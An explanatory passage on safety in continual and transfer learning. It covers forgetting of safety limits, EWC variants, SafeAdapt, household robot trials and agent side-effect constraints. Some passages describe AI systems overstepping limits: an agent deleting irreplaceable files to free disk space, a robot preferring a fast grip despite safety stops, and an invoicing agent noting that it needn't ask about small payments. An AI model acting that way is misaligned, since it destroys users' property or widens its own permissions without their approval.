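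This would suit a software agent with a short, explicit plan for paying invoices. The agent could learn to check a second folder for missing invoices, verify the new plan against the rule "Never pay more than 50 euros without asking", and then use it. As with a shield, the guarantee would depend on the model's accuracy. If the model represented two 30-euro payments for one purchase as separate purchases, the plan could pass the check and still defeat the purpose of the rule.

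A new task can also bring a new property to check, and the agent then has to check even the unchanged parts of its plan. The harder problem is that most current agents have no such plan. Their policy is a neural network, and one update for a new task can change nearly all of its weights, so the agent can't recheck only a small part.

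## How learning a new task can undo safe behaviour

Suppose the household robot has learned to slow its arm whenever a toddler is near the table, and then spends a month learning to iron in an empty laundry room. The new data includes no toddlers, so training doesn't penalise changes to the robot's neural network that also make the arm move fast near one. When the robot returns to the kitchen, it may no longer slow its arm near a toddler, and people couldn't detect this change from its record up to that day.

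### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) explain in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that catastrophic forgetting happens because the weights that matter for an old task change to suit a new one. Mixing data from all the tasks during training prevents this, but the agent has to store and replay old data, in amounts that grow with the number of tasks.

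An agent can forget a safety limit as easily as a skill, because its network stores both in the same weights. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) trained agents to cross a small frozen lake without falling into holes, then trained them on a second lake with the holes elsewhere. The agents learned with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which discourages large changes to the policy in any one update, and their input identified the lake they were on. After training on the second lake, only one agent in ten still avoided the holes on the first.

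The agents still preferred a safe action in 88 per cent of the squares where a wrong move could end in a hole. But one wrong move is enough to make a crossing unsafe, so losing a small part of the safe behaviour made nearly all crossings unsafe. In a second test, agents had to collect good apples and leave poisoned ones. After training on a new layout, they preferred a safe action in 93 per cent of the old layout's critical states. None took a poisoned apple there, because their usual routes avoided the states they now got wrong. Testing an agent only on its usual route can therefore miss this kind of loss.

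A network can also lose its ability to learn, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) demonstrated a severe loss over a sequence of thousands of image-recognition tasks. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found it in DQN and Rainbow, two standard algorithms that estimate action values with neural networks. Replacing one component of the network reduced the loss, but the agents still could not reuse past experience effectively. Researchers are still studying the causes, for instance in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026).

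A robot that forgets may violate a safety limit it learned earlier, and a robot that has lost plasticity may be unable to learn a new limit when the household buys a glass table.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues' remedy is *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC). A large network can perform a task equally well with many different settings of its weights, so a good setting for the new task probably exists near the old one. EWC looks for it by adding a penalty to the new task's loss:

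L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᴬᵢ)²

L_B is the loss on new task B, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᴬᵢ is its value at the end of old task A. λ sets how much the old task counts. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, measures how important the weight was to the old task. To estimate it, the program runs the old policy on the old task and averages the square of the derivative of log p(action) with respect to that weight. Fᵢ is large if a small change in the weight would noticeably change the agent's choices.

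Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs for more important weights. Suppose a weight θ ended the old task at 0, and the new task's loss is ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1. The sum of this loss and the penalty is lowest at θ = 1/(1 + λF), so the weight moves to 0.1 if λF is 9 and to 0.9 if λF is 1/9.

The springs need to differ in stiffness. When the researchers used equally stiff springs for all weights on a series of digit-recognition tasks, the network remembered the first task fairly well but could not learn the second properly. They also trained agents on ten Atari games in turn, giving one point for each game played at human level or better. Without EWC the total stayed below 1, while agents with EWC learned to play several games. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the work on image tasks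 in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* and again found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting, though it slightly impaired the learning of new tasks.

None of these tests involved a safety limit, and EWC may protect safe behaviour less well than it protects skill. The program estimates F from states that the trained policy visits. A robot that has learned to keep away from the stove is seldom near it, so EWC may only weakly resist changes to the weights that control what the robot would do there. On the frozen lake, six in ten agents stayed safe with EWC, compared with one in ten without it.

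### A definition with both requirements

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, combine memory and safety in one definition. Each task has its own dynamics, reward, costs and cost limits. While learning the present task, the agent looks for the policy π that has the highest value on that task and also satisfies

V_κ(π) ≥ V_κ(π_κ) − ε for every earlier task κ

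J_κ(π) ≤ d_κ for every earlier task κ and for the present one

V_κ(π) is the value of policy π on task κ, π_κ is the best policy the agent had for that task, and ε is the amount of forgetting the designers accept. J_κ(π) is the expected discounted cost on task κ, and d_κ is its limit. While the robot learns to iron, its current policy must therefore still be able to clear the table almost as well as before and keep to the kitchen's limits if someone calls it back.

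Coursey and colleagues assume that tasks change abruptly and drastically, and that the agent knows when they change. Without the second assumption, the results would depend on how well a separate program detected the changes. They also assume that safety limits apply on average, so a single violation is acceptable. They treat catastrophic forgetting as the main difficulty of continual learning, ahead of loss of plasticity.

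The experiments covered eight methods on simulated robots, with five runs per method. Tasks recur during each run to test what the agent remembers.

| | Running robot | Four-legged robot | Arm near a coffee mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | It loses its front or back leg, or gets it back | It loses both front or both back legs, or gets them back | It closes a tap, pushes a button or closes a drawer |
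| Reward | Mainly speed | Speed and staying upright | Progress on the task |
| Cost of each step | 1 if faster than 3.21 m/s | 1 if faster than 2.62 m/s | The mug's tilt in degrees |
| Steps between changes | 1 million | 1 million | 2 million |

The mug stands between the arm and its goal, in a different place in each attempt. If the mug falls over, the attempt continues, with a cost of 90 at every step from then on.

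### Safe EWC and CF-EWC

Two of the eight methods were the researchers' own. *Safe EWC* adds elastic weight consolidation to PPO and subtracts the cost from the reward:

r′ = r − βC, with β = 5

At each step, the running robot's reward is roughly its speed in metres per second, minus a penalty of 5 if it breaks the speed limit. It would get about 4 − 5 = −1 at 4 m/s, compared with about 3.2 just under the limit, so breaking the limit would increase its reward only above 8.2 m/s. Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas had introduced this method in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025), after finding that PPO with ordinary EWC forgot less than constrained policy optimisation (CPO) but heavily violated the safety limit.

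*Cost-Fisher EWC* (CF-EWC) keeps the reward unchanged but adjusts how strongly each weight is held near its old value. When the program estimates F, it divides each sample by 1 plus its cost. A step with no cost counts fully, a step with a cost of 1 counts half, and a step with the mug on its side counts 1/91. The agent is then freer to change the weights behind its unsafe actions, but its reward gives it no incentive to change them in a safer direction.

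Coursey and colleagues also tried adding the cost to the network's loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The results matched those of PPO with ordinary EWC to the last digit. Coursey and colleagues suggest that the cost was too weak relative to the other loss terms. A simpler explanation is that a recorded cost does not depend on the network's weights, so adding it to the loss cannot change an update.

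### Reward, forgetting and cost

The tables below give averages over all tasks. Forgetting is the drop in reward between the end of one visit to a task and the start of the next, divided by the range over which the reward had improved. Cost is the total accumulated during training on each visit to a task.

| Method | Running: reward | Forgetting | Cost | Four-legged: reward | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
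| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 | 3,282 | 0.022 | 9,181 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 | 3,645 | 0.008 | 11,062 |
| Experience replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 | – | – | – |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 | 2,709 | 0.303 | 886 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 | 2,676 | 0.001 | 1,010 |
| PPO-Lagrangian with PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 | 2,689 | 0.013 | 801 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 | 2,690 | 0.051 | 312 |
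| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 | 3,740 | 0.006 | 11,209 |

Experience replay, which mixes stored experience into each update, ran out of memory on the other two robots. For the arm, the researchers measured forgetting by success rate instead of reward.

| Method | Arm: success | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 88% | 0.366 | 130,253 |
| CPO | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 |
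| PPO-Lagrangian | 12% | 0.025 | 55,758 |
| PPO-Lagrangian with PID | 1% | −0.618 | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 79% | 0.510 | 126,259 |

The PID version's success rate changed by at most about one percentage point on any task. Its forgetting score of −0.618 makes the improvement between visits look large because the calculation divides by the agent's progress, and the agent had learned very little.

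### Whether safety conflicts with memory

Coursey and colleagues conclude that keeping to safety limits is in fundamental tension with avoiding forgetting. The strongest evidence is CPO, which had much lower safety costs than PPO on both walking robots but the highest forgetting in all three environments. However, CPO builds on a different learning algorithm, TRPO, and the study did not test TRPO without a safety limit. On the running robot, CPO also had a learning rate more than three times PPO's and a network with 128 neurons, compared with 32 for PPO. Any of these differences could have caused the forgetting.

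The Lagrangian methods, which adjust the penalty for cost during training, are fairer to compare with PPO because they build on it. On the running robot, the version with PID had 92 per cent lower costs than PPO and forgot exactly as much. On the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian had 89 per cent lower costs and forgot almost nothing on average.

That average is misleading, though, because gains on two tasks nearly cancel out forgetting on the third. When PPO-Lagrangian returned to the robot without front legs, its reward was 537 lower than at the end of its last visit, while on the other two tasks it was 222 and 310 higher. Plain PPO lost 602 on the robot without front legs, so there's no sign that the safety limit made PPO-Lagrangian forget more.

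Better memory could also lead to more violations. Adding EWC to PPO lowered the cost by 13 per cent on the running robot but raised it by 20 per cent on the four-legged robot and 16 per cent on the arm. These changes are small compared with the variation between runs.

The results show a much clearer conflict between safety and reward. On the undamaged running robot, PPO earned a reward of 3,892 with a cost of 20,007, while Safe EWC earned 2,450 with a cost of 433. The task creates this conflict by rewarding speed while also limiting it. When the robot had lost its front leg and could not run as fast, PPO's cost fell to 903. Forgetting how to run would also make the robot safer by slowing it down, and Coursey and colleagues attribute experience replay's low cost largely to its poor running.

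The measure of forgetting also doesn't account for the speed limit. If an agent ran at 4 m/s on its first visit and 3 m/s on its second, the slowdown would count as forgetting, even though the agent now obeys the limit.

Safe EWC has the best combination of low cost and low forgetting on the running robot. It isn't clear how much of this comes from EWC, because the researchers did not test PPO with the penalised reward alone. On the four-legged robot, both Lagrangian methods, which don't use EWC, forgot less than Safe EWC.

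### The mug tasks

With the arm, Safe EWC succeeded 14 per cent of the time overall, while PPO, which ignored safety, succeeded 89 per cent of the time. On the button task, PPO was also safer. It pushed the button in every test, forgot almost nothing about the task between visits, and had an average safety cost of 4,296. Safe EWC succeeded 39 per cent of the time, with a cost about ten times as high, at 42,172. Perhaps PPO soon learned a direct route that missed the mug, while Safe EWC, which was penalised for unsafe behaviour, kept moving around without learning the task.

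The size of the penalty may be part of the problem. With β at 5, a fallen mug subtracts 450 from the reward at every step, which could easily outweigh the small rewards that guide the arm. The researchers gave the Lagrangian methods and CPO a cost limit of 25 because they considered a tilt of 25 degrees tolerable, but the definition limits the total cost. Over a 500-step attempt, that allows an average tilt of only 0.05 degrees before discounting. A limit set for each step might also have left more room for learning.

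Costs also varied widely between runs. For closing the tap, PPO's average cost was 289,831 with a standard deviation of 362,416, which is larger than the gap between PPO's average and any other method's. Five runs are too few to rank most of the methods on these tasks.

Coursey and colleagues also found that CPO's cost jumped when the arm switched from the tap to the button, although the rule about the mug was the same. They take this as a sign that CPO forgot the rule. The first jump could equally mean that the arm had never learned to avoid the mug on its way to the button. A second jump, when the button task came back, is better evidence of forgetting. Safe EWC showed no such jumps, but its cost over all its training on the button was five times CPO's.

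### Protecting safe behaviour directly

The reward-based measure cannot settle whether an agent has forgotten a limit. For that, experimenters have to return the agent to the old task and count violations there, as in the frozen lake experiment. Coursey and colleagues recommend that future methods protect the safety limit explicitly. SafeAdapt does this as follows:

1. Engineers label the unsafe actions of the old task, such as stepping towards a neighbouring hole. The program lists every state that has at least one.
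2. The program finds a range for each weight such that *any* combination of weights within those ranges prefers a safe action in all the listed states.
3. The agent trains on the new task. After every update, the program moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest end of it.

To check the second step, the program adds up the probabilities of the safe actions in each state. The sum must exceed M/(1 + M), where M is the largest number of safe actions in any listed state. For example, if M is 3, the sum must exceed 3/4. In a state with three safe actions and one unsafe action, the unsafe action then has a probability below 1/4 and at least one safe action has a probability above 1/4, so the agent's most probable action is safe.

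EWC penalises changes to important weights, but a strong enough reward can outweigh that penalty. Here, no reward can push a weight outside its allowed range. On the frozen lake, all ten agents learned the second layout and stayed safe on the first. The third step resembles the projection used by Bou Ammar and colleagues, except that the program calculates the allowed weights from labelled actions instead of having designers specify them.

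The guarantee covers only the old task, so the agent may fall into any number of holes while it learns the second lake. The guarantee also assumes that the agent always takes the action it ranks highest, which it does not do while exploring. The method needs a complete list of dangerous states, which is possible for a lake of 16 squares but not for a kitchen. The allowed ranges may also contain no policy that is good at the new task. On a lake of 64 squares, performance on the second layout was already slightly lower than with the unprotected methods.

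Penalising cost while the agent adapts is less rigorous but works on larger problems. Josifovski, Gu and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025). They found that elastic weight consolidation (EWC) alone did not stop the arm from hitting its joint limits, but EWC with a separate cost objective preserved both safety and the general policy.

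### Changes the agent does not notice

All of these methods require a signal when one task ends and the next begins. EWC saves the weights and estimates F at that moment. If a robot that has been handling dry glasses starts to receive wet ones without that signal, EWC saves nothing, and the policy for dry glasses has no protection.

False alarms have the opposite effect and make the weights harder to move, because each one adds another set of springs. In the earlier example, a weight with λF of 1 would move halfway to its new value after one saved task, but only 1/11 of the way if the program had saved the same task ten times.

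Agents can sometimes detect changes themselves. In Kirkpatrick and colleagues' Atari test, agents that had to infer which game they were playing did almost as well as agents that were told. But two video games look far less alike than a wet glass and a dry one. Coursey and colleagues expect subtle changes to be harder to detect but also to require less adaptation. That may be true of performance, but it is less convincing for safety, since a thin film of water is enough to make a familiar grip fail.

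Several methods adjust safety limits as conditions change. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) gives the policy an estimate of present conditions and also adapts the constraints to that estimate. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that limits fixed at design time can become invalid when conditions shift, and uses forecasts to update them. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, compares the forecast change with how fast the agent can adapt. If a floor will be icy within 100 steps and the agent needs 500 to learn to walk on ice, a shield restricts its actions beforehand.

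These methods are promising for gradual changes such as wear or weather, but they depend on the quality of the estimate or forecast. A robot has little basis for forecasting a sudden change, such as a toddler wandering into the kitchen.

### Old memories that are unsafe in a new task

An agent that forgets nothing can still be unsafe, because what it learned about safety may be out of date. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on robots that improve themselves, recommends checking old safety labels against the present dynamics and sensors.

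Suppose the weight in the earlier example controls the robot's grip, with 0 best for dry glasses and 1 best for wet ones. Wet glasses slip at anything below 0.8. If λF is 9, EWC holds the weight at 0.1 and the robot keeps dropping wet glasses. CF-EWC would do the same, because it fully protects the light grip, which had no cost on dry glasses. SafeAdapt could be stricter still, since it would forbid a firm grip altogether if the allowed range ended at 0.5.

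Now suppose that the dry glasses have thin stems, which break at anything above 0.5, so no single grip is safe for both wet and dry glasses. If the robot can't tell them apart, no policy can satisfy Coursey and colleagues' definition, however well the robot learns and remembers. It needs another input, such as a reading from a slip sensor. That makes a safe policy possible, but the robot could still forget it. The agents on the frozen lake could always tell which lake they were on, and nine out of ten still forgot where it was safe to step.

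## Household robots

Some humanoid robots already have sensors that might help them tell a wet glass from a dry one. The fingertips of Figure's humanoid, Figure 03, detect forces as light as three grams, according to The Decoder. In January 2026 Figure released a video of this robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen. *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* (Ngo, 2026) describes a four-minute run of 61 actions without human intervention.

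The Decoder noted that Figure gave no error rates for the run in the video. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) explains that Helix 02, the neural network that controlled the robot, relied on data from the places where the robot would later work. A buyer's dishwasher has a latch, racks and plates that the robot has never touched. To load it, the robot needs skills learned in many earlier trials, and the harm those trials do depends on where they happen.

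| Place | What the robot can learn there | What a failed trial can damage |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Balance, reaching, the order of the steps | Nothing physical |
| Staffed laboratory | How real plates slip and real racks jam | The robot, test crockery, possibly a technician |
| Customer's home | This latch, these glasses, this family's habits | The family and its belongings |

Figure used simulation to train whole-body control, the part best suited to it. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a controller trained on over 1,000 hours of human motion data and with reinforcement learning in simulation, where much of the robot's falling could take place. Contact between objects, such as a plate catching on the wires of a rack, is harder to simulate. Humanoid, a company that makes robots for factories and warehouses, says in *KinetIQ Ascend* that reproducing grippers, objects and the way they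 touch across many environments is still challenging.

### A fixed policy in 30 homes

With Helix 2.5, announced on 17 September 2026, Figure tried to make a robot that would not have to learn anything in the customer's home. It first trained a network on Index, its own collection of recordings of people doing everyday activities. Contributors film themselves with a phone app and wearable cameras. Alexander Levi's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports Figure's estimate that Index grows by about 35 minutes of video every second, equivalent to 2,100 people filming around the clock.

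Figure then fine-tuned this network separately for folding towels, tidying toys and making beds, and tested the robot in 30 homes it had rented in the San Francisco Bay Area. The fine-tuning data came from other locations. The test did not include loading a dishwasher, so it is only indirect evidence about that task.

The robot used one fixed set of weights per chore in all 30 homes. Figure kept the test toys, towels and bedding out of the data for the chores, and both an AI model and human reviewers checked for overlap. To pass a trial, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, fold four towels and put them in a basket, or pull the duvet and both pillows into place, depending on the chore. It had time limits, such as one minute per toy, and got no partial credit. If a person had to intervene for safety, the trial ended and counted as a failure.

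For comparison, Figure trained a second policy on the same chore data, with the same architecture and settings, but started it from random weights instead of the network trained on Index. Park Junghwan (2026) transcribed the numbers from Figure's chart in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a post on a Korean programming forum.

| Chore | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
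| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making beds | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

(Figure's text gives 9 per cent for the lower total, although 35 of 420 is 8.3 per cent.) These figures come from the company and, as Gulf News points out, have not had independent peer review. If they are right, they are good evidence of transfer, because only the pretraining differed between the two policies. In Taylor and Stone's terms, the jumpstart was 48 percentage points. Infobae adds that Helix 2.5 matched the success rate of an earlier Helix 02 policy while using half as much data to adapt to the task. This is the most direct support for replacing learning in the home with transfer, because the older policy had been trained with data from the test site itself.

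Scoring whole tasks makes the gap between the policies look wider than scoring single objects would. If each of 14 toys had the same independent chance of reaching the basket, success rates of 40 and 5 per cent on the whole task would correspond to about 94 and 81 per cent per toy. By the same arithmetic, a robot that placed each dish correctly 94 per cent of the time would complete a dishwasher load of 20 dishes only about 29 per cent of the time.

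### What the other 44 per cent implies

The robot failed in 183 trials. The success rate would count a towel that missed the basket the same as a person having to stop the robot from hurting someone, so it doesn't measure damage, near misses or human interventions. Successful trials could also include damage, because the robot could scrape a table leg on its way to the last toy and still meet the stated conditions for a pass.

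A robot with a fixed policy won't break a family's crockery by trying random actions, but it also can't learn from its failures. How much this matters depends on how the failures are spread between homes. If the robot had a 56 per cent chance of making the bed in every home, and each attempt were independent, allowing two attempts would raise its success rate to about 81 per cent. If it always succeeded in 56 per cent of homes and never in the others, a second attempt wouldn't help. The overall rate is consistent with both cases, but success rates for each home would show which is closer to the truth.

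Thirty homes is also a small sample for finding rare dangers. Even if a hazard was absent from 30 randomly chosen homes, it could still be present in almost 10 per cent of all homes (at 95 per cent confidence). Homes that a company rents for a test are not a random sample, and they may well have had no toddlers or pets.

One way to deal with the failures is to have a person help. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that 1X, another robot maker, will deliver its NEO home robot with basic autonomy and let owners schedule remote supervision by an expert for unfamiliar chores. An expert could guide the robot through its first load of the dishwasher. The robot would be supervised as in a laboratory trial, but a stranger would be able to see the owner's kitchen. Alternatively, Figure could retrain its policy centrally and send out a new version.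 The robot could also learn from its own attempts, which other companies have tried.

### Learning from corrections

Physical Intelligence, a company that develops control models for robots, compares its training method to learning how to assemble boxes. In *π\*0.6* (2025) it describes a teacher who first demonstrates the task and then corrects the learner's mistakes, after which the learner practises alone. The model is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in the paper of the same name, call the training method RECAP. It works roughly as follows:

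1. People operate the robot remotely to demonstrate the task.
2. The robot tries the task itself. A person watches and takes over when it makes a mistake, and the program records the robot's actions and the correction.
3. A value function learns from these attempts to predict how far the robot is from finishing successfully.
4. The program labels an action as good if it brought success closer than the value function had predicted. The policy trains on good and bad actions together, with the label as an extra input.
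5. At work, the robot always receives the label "good" as its input, so it produces the kind of action that earned that label.

A human correction can prevent a breakage and teach the robot how to recover. Suppose the robot catches a plate on the rack and keeps pushing. A person takes over, backs the arm away, tilts the plate and lowers it into the slot. Demonstrations alone might never include this situation, because a skilled operator seldom catches the plate. However, RECAP treats human corrections as good without checking them against the value function, so if the person is in a hurry and wrenches the plate free, the robot learns to do that too.

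Amin and colleagues report that, on some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks the robot finished per hour and roughly halved its failures. Neither measure counts broken objects or near misses, or shows how often a person had to take over during training. The frequency of takeovers would matter to a family because it indicates how closely someone would have to watch the robot while it learned to use their dishwasher.

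Physical Intelligence has since extended what its robots can do. The company lists a December 2025 post on fine-tuning its latest model for very difficult manipulation tasks and a March 2026 post on memory for tasks longer than ten minutes. Memory would help a robot load a dishwasher, because it could remember that the lower rack was full after turning away to fetch a pan. The list describes both developments in terms of capability and gives no figures on harm during learning.

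### Practice on bottles

The company Humanoid runs reinforcement learning around the clock on physical robots at its own facilities, and plans to use the same training loop at customers' sites. The policies start from human demonstrations, and reinforcement learning then trains them further with a reward for success, small penalties for errors such as a bad grasp, and a discount factor that makes quick success worth more.

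| Task | Practice | Throughput | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving steel rings to a conveyor | About 5 days | 291 to 412 rings an hour | 60% to 67% of grasps |
| Handing a bottle to a person | About 3 days | Up 85% | 80% to 98% |
| Lifting a tote with both arms | About 4 days | 122 to 279 an hour | 77.6% to 98.9% |

Humanoid measured these gains against the starting policy, which it continued to run in about a tenth of the episodes. In another run, the reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75, but the starting policy improved just as much because conditions at the workstation had changed. Anyone who judged a household robot by its record alone could mistake a similar change in the home for progress. For instance, the robot might break fewer plates because the family had bought sturdier ones.

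After practising only with water bottles, the handover robot also made 40 per cent more successful picks per hour with snack cans and 13 per cent more with small soft bags. Humanoid takes this as a sign that practice on one object improves the general skill of picking. However, the cans and bags were already in the demonstration data, so the result does not show whether such practice helps with kinds of object that are new to the robot. Humanoid also says that the robot improved less with bags partly because they need a strategy it never had a chance to practise. Similarly, practice with mugs might help a household robot handle bowls but help little with a floppy plastic lid.

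A robot that handles each dish correctly 98 per cent of the time would mishandle at least one dish in a third of 20-dish loads. At Humanoid's target of 99.9 per cent, it would do so in one load out of 50.

The robot sometimes performed much worse during practice than at the end. To make it faster, Humanoid raised its speed in steps and let it adapt to each one. On one task, the average reward, which is roughly the success rate, fell from about 0.8 to 0.4 when the speed went up by a quarter, and then recovered. A company can accept this in its own workshop, but a family would have to put up with a robot that was suddenly about half as reliable before it became both faster and reliable again.

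Long training also made joints that weren't needed for the task, such as those of the idle arm, drift slowly out of position. The reward did not capture this drift. In a narrow kitchen, a drifting arm could knock a glass off the counter while the other arm loads plates correctly. Humanoid fixed the drift by adding a term to the training loss.

Humanoid measures one kind of safety event during learning. A wrist sensor stops the robot when the force crosses a threshold, and Humanoid says these stops became less and less frequent over a run. The text of its write-up gives no numbers for the stops, and Humanoid doesn't count damaged objects or near misses. It reports that the ring task needed no human interventions, but this covers only the evaluations, not the days of practice before them.

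The robot learns to avoid these stops because a stop ends the attempt and forfeits the reward for success, but this incentive is weak. Suppose a fast grip succeeds after 10 seconds in 98 per cent of attempts and otherwise triggers a stop, while a careful grip always succeeds after 13 seconds. If the reward loses 1 per cent of its value each second, the fast grip is worth about 0.886 and the careful one 0.878, so the robot will choose the fast grip despite the stops. A constrained Markov decision process could limit the stops directly.

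Humanoid wants to treat each intervention by a supervisor at customers' sites as a sign of failure that the policy should learn to avoid. This works for mistakes that somebody sees. If a household robot puts a wooden chopping board in the dishwasher while everyone is out, nobody intervenes, and the lack of correction may teach it that the board belongs there.

### Adding a safety limit to adaptation

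SafeVLA (2025) applies the constrained approach, with a Lagrange multiplier, to vision-language-action models that learn chores in simulated homes. It reports about 84 per cent fewer safety violations than the leading earlier method, with slightly better task success. Unlike the company results, this figure is based on a count of unsafe events. But the events were counted in simulation after training, so the figure doesn't measure violations during training or show how the robot would behave in a real kitchen.

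Josifovski and colleagues study the next stage, when a policy leaves the simulator and continues to learn. They first trained a policy in a simulator whose physical properties varied at random. A policy that has to work under all those conditions is robust but inefficient on any particular robot, so they let it adapt on a real arm, with elastic weight consolidation and a safety cost. Similarly, a robot using a dishwasher might at first slide every rack slowly in case it sticks, then learn that this dishwasher's racks run smoothly. Their arm could detect when it reached a joint limit, so the safety cost was easy to record. To learn from a cost for cracking glasses, a kitchen robot would need some way to detect a hairline crack.

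### Force and speed limits

Some protection does not depend on what the robot has learned. Humanoid uses *active compliance*, which makes the arm yield when it meets unexpected resistance. This works only until a joint reaches the end of its range, after which the force goes straight into the robot's structure. A stiffer arm is more likely to stay within its range but absorbs less of a blow. The wrist sensor is an independent second safeguard. When it stops the robot, the program plays the latest commands in reverse to pull the arm back quickly.

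A force limit has to be high enough for the job. Suppose that pushing in a full dishwasher rack takes 30 newtons and the stem of a wine glass snaps at 10 (both numbers are invented). Any limit that lets the robot push in the rack also lets it break the glass. The robot could switch limits according to what it is holding, but then the safeguard would depend on recognising the glass, which is a learned skill. The force sensor also responds only after contact. If an arm moves at half a metre per second and takes a tenth of a second to stop, it travels up to 5 centimetres further.

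Halving the speed of a robot's arm cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter, so speed limits reduce the harm from a collision more than proportionally. They may also be only a small inconvenience to a household. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but that a household robot working while its user is away could be five times slower without losing its value. If the house is empty, the robot can't hit anyone, but nobody can stop or correct it either unless someone is watching remotely.

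Factories can physically separate robots from people. Market Business News reports that BMW installed extra safety barriers and partitions for a ten-month trial in which an earlier Figure robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts. A family can't fence off its kitchen every evening, although it could keep a toddler out while the robot loads the dishwasher.

None of these safeguards prevents harm that takes little force or speed. A robot can slowly place a knife point up in the cutlery basket, or leave a detergent tablet where a child can reach it. Stopping can also be dangerous, because a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, and a robot that stops while holding a pan of hot water still has to put it down.

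## Networked software agents

A software agent can stop at any moment without causing a physical accident, but it can still destroy things its user wanted to keep. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagined a program that is told to bring disk use below 90 per cent and does so by deleting irreplaceable files without first copying them to tape. To prevent such side effects, they proposed two constraints that apply whatever the agent's goal.

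The first, *dont-disturb*, forbids the agent to make a condition C false at any point. For every step j,

if W₀ ⊨ C, then Wⱼ ⊨ C

W₀ describes the world when the agent receives its command, Wⱼ describes it after the j-th action, and ⊨ means "implies". C might be "this file is on the disk or on tape", checked separately for each file. The agent does not have to recover a file that was already missing when it received the command.

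The second, *restore*, applies only once the agent has finished, after its last action n:

if W₀ ⊨ C, then Wₙ ⊨ C, unless the goal itself requires C to be false

An agent may therefore uncompress old mail files to search them, as long as it compresses them again afterwards.

Dont-disturb takes priority over the user's command, which takes priority over restore. The agent must therefore refuse to free disk space if the only way is to delete files that have no copy, but it obeys a command even if it has to leave one file uncompressed.

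Before adding an action to its plan, the agent checks the action's effects against every dont-disturb constraint. Deleting the only copy of a paper would violate the constraint on files, so the agent either copies the paper to tape first or looks for another plan.

These constraints carry over to new tasks without any learning. A constraint that protects files while the agent frees disk space also protects them while it sorts mail. Weld and Etzioni decided against engineering safe reactions for each goal because a general-purpose agent has too many goals.

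However, the method assumes that the agent knows the complete initial state and the exact effect of every action, and that nothing else changes the world. None of these assumptions holds for an agent that pays invoices through a web service. Weld and Etzioni wrote that the most important open question was how to weaken them.

### Training across many environments

A language-model agent usually has no list of effects to check, so it must learn from training what not to change. Developers train such agents by reinforcement learning on large collections of *environments*. Each environment contains a task, some tools (such as a browser or a code editor), and a grader that assigns the reward. The agent might repair a program until it passes its tests in one environment and look up a fact on a website in another.

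Training one policy on all these environments is multi-task learning, but the developer also wants transfer, because users will bring tasks that none of the environments included. OpenAI now trains its most capable models on saved copies of web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that many of these models will power agents that browse websites and use apps for people. Training on saved pages is useful only if the skills transfer to live ones.

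The number of environments makes it hard to know what an agent has earned reward for. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), an OpenAI security engineer wrote that thousands of researchers build, change and test them. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them.

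### Notes and memories

Most released agents follow the train-then-fix arrangement and keep fixed weights, but they can still learn during use if they store notes. The policy is then π(a | s, m), where m is the stored text, and the agent acts differently when m changes.

Suppose the invoicing agent notes that one supplier's bills belong in a separate folder. It will file that supplier's next bill correctly at the first attempt, which is a jumpstart without training. But if the user approves one payment of 40 euros and the agent notes "no need to ask about small payments", the note will cause harmful transfer on every later job.

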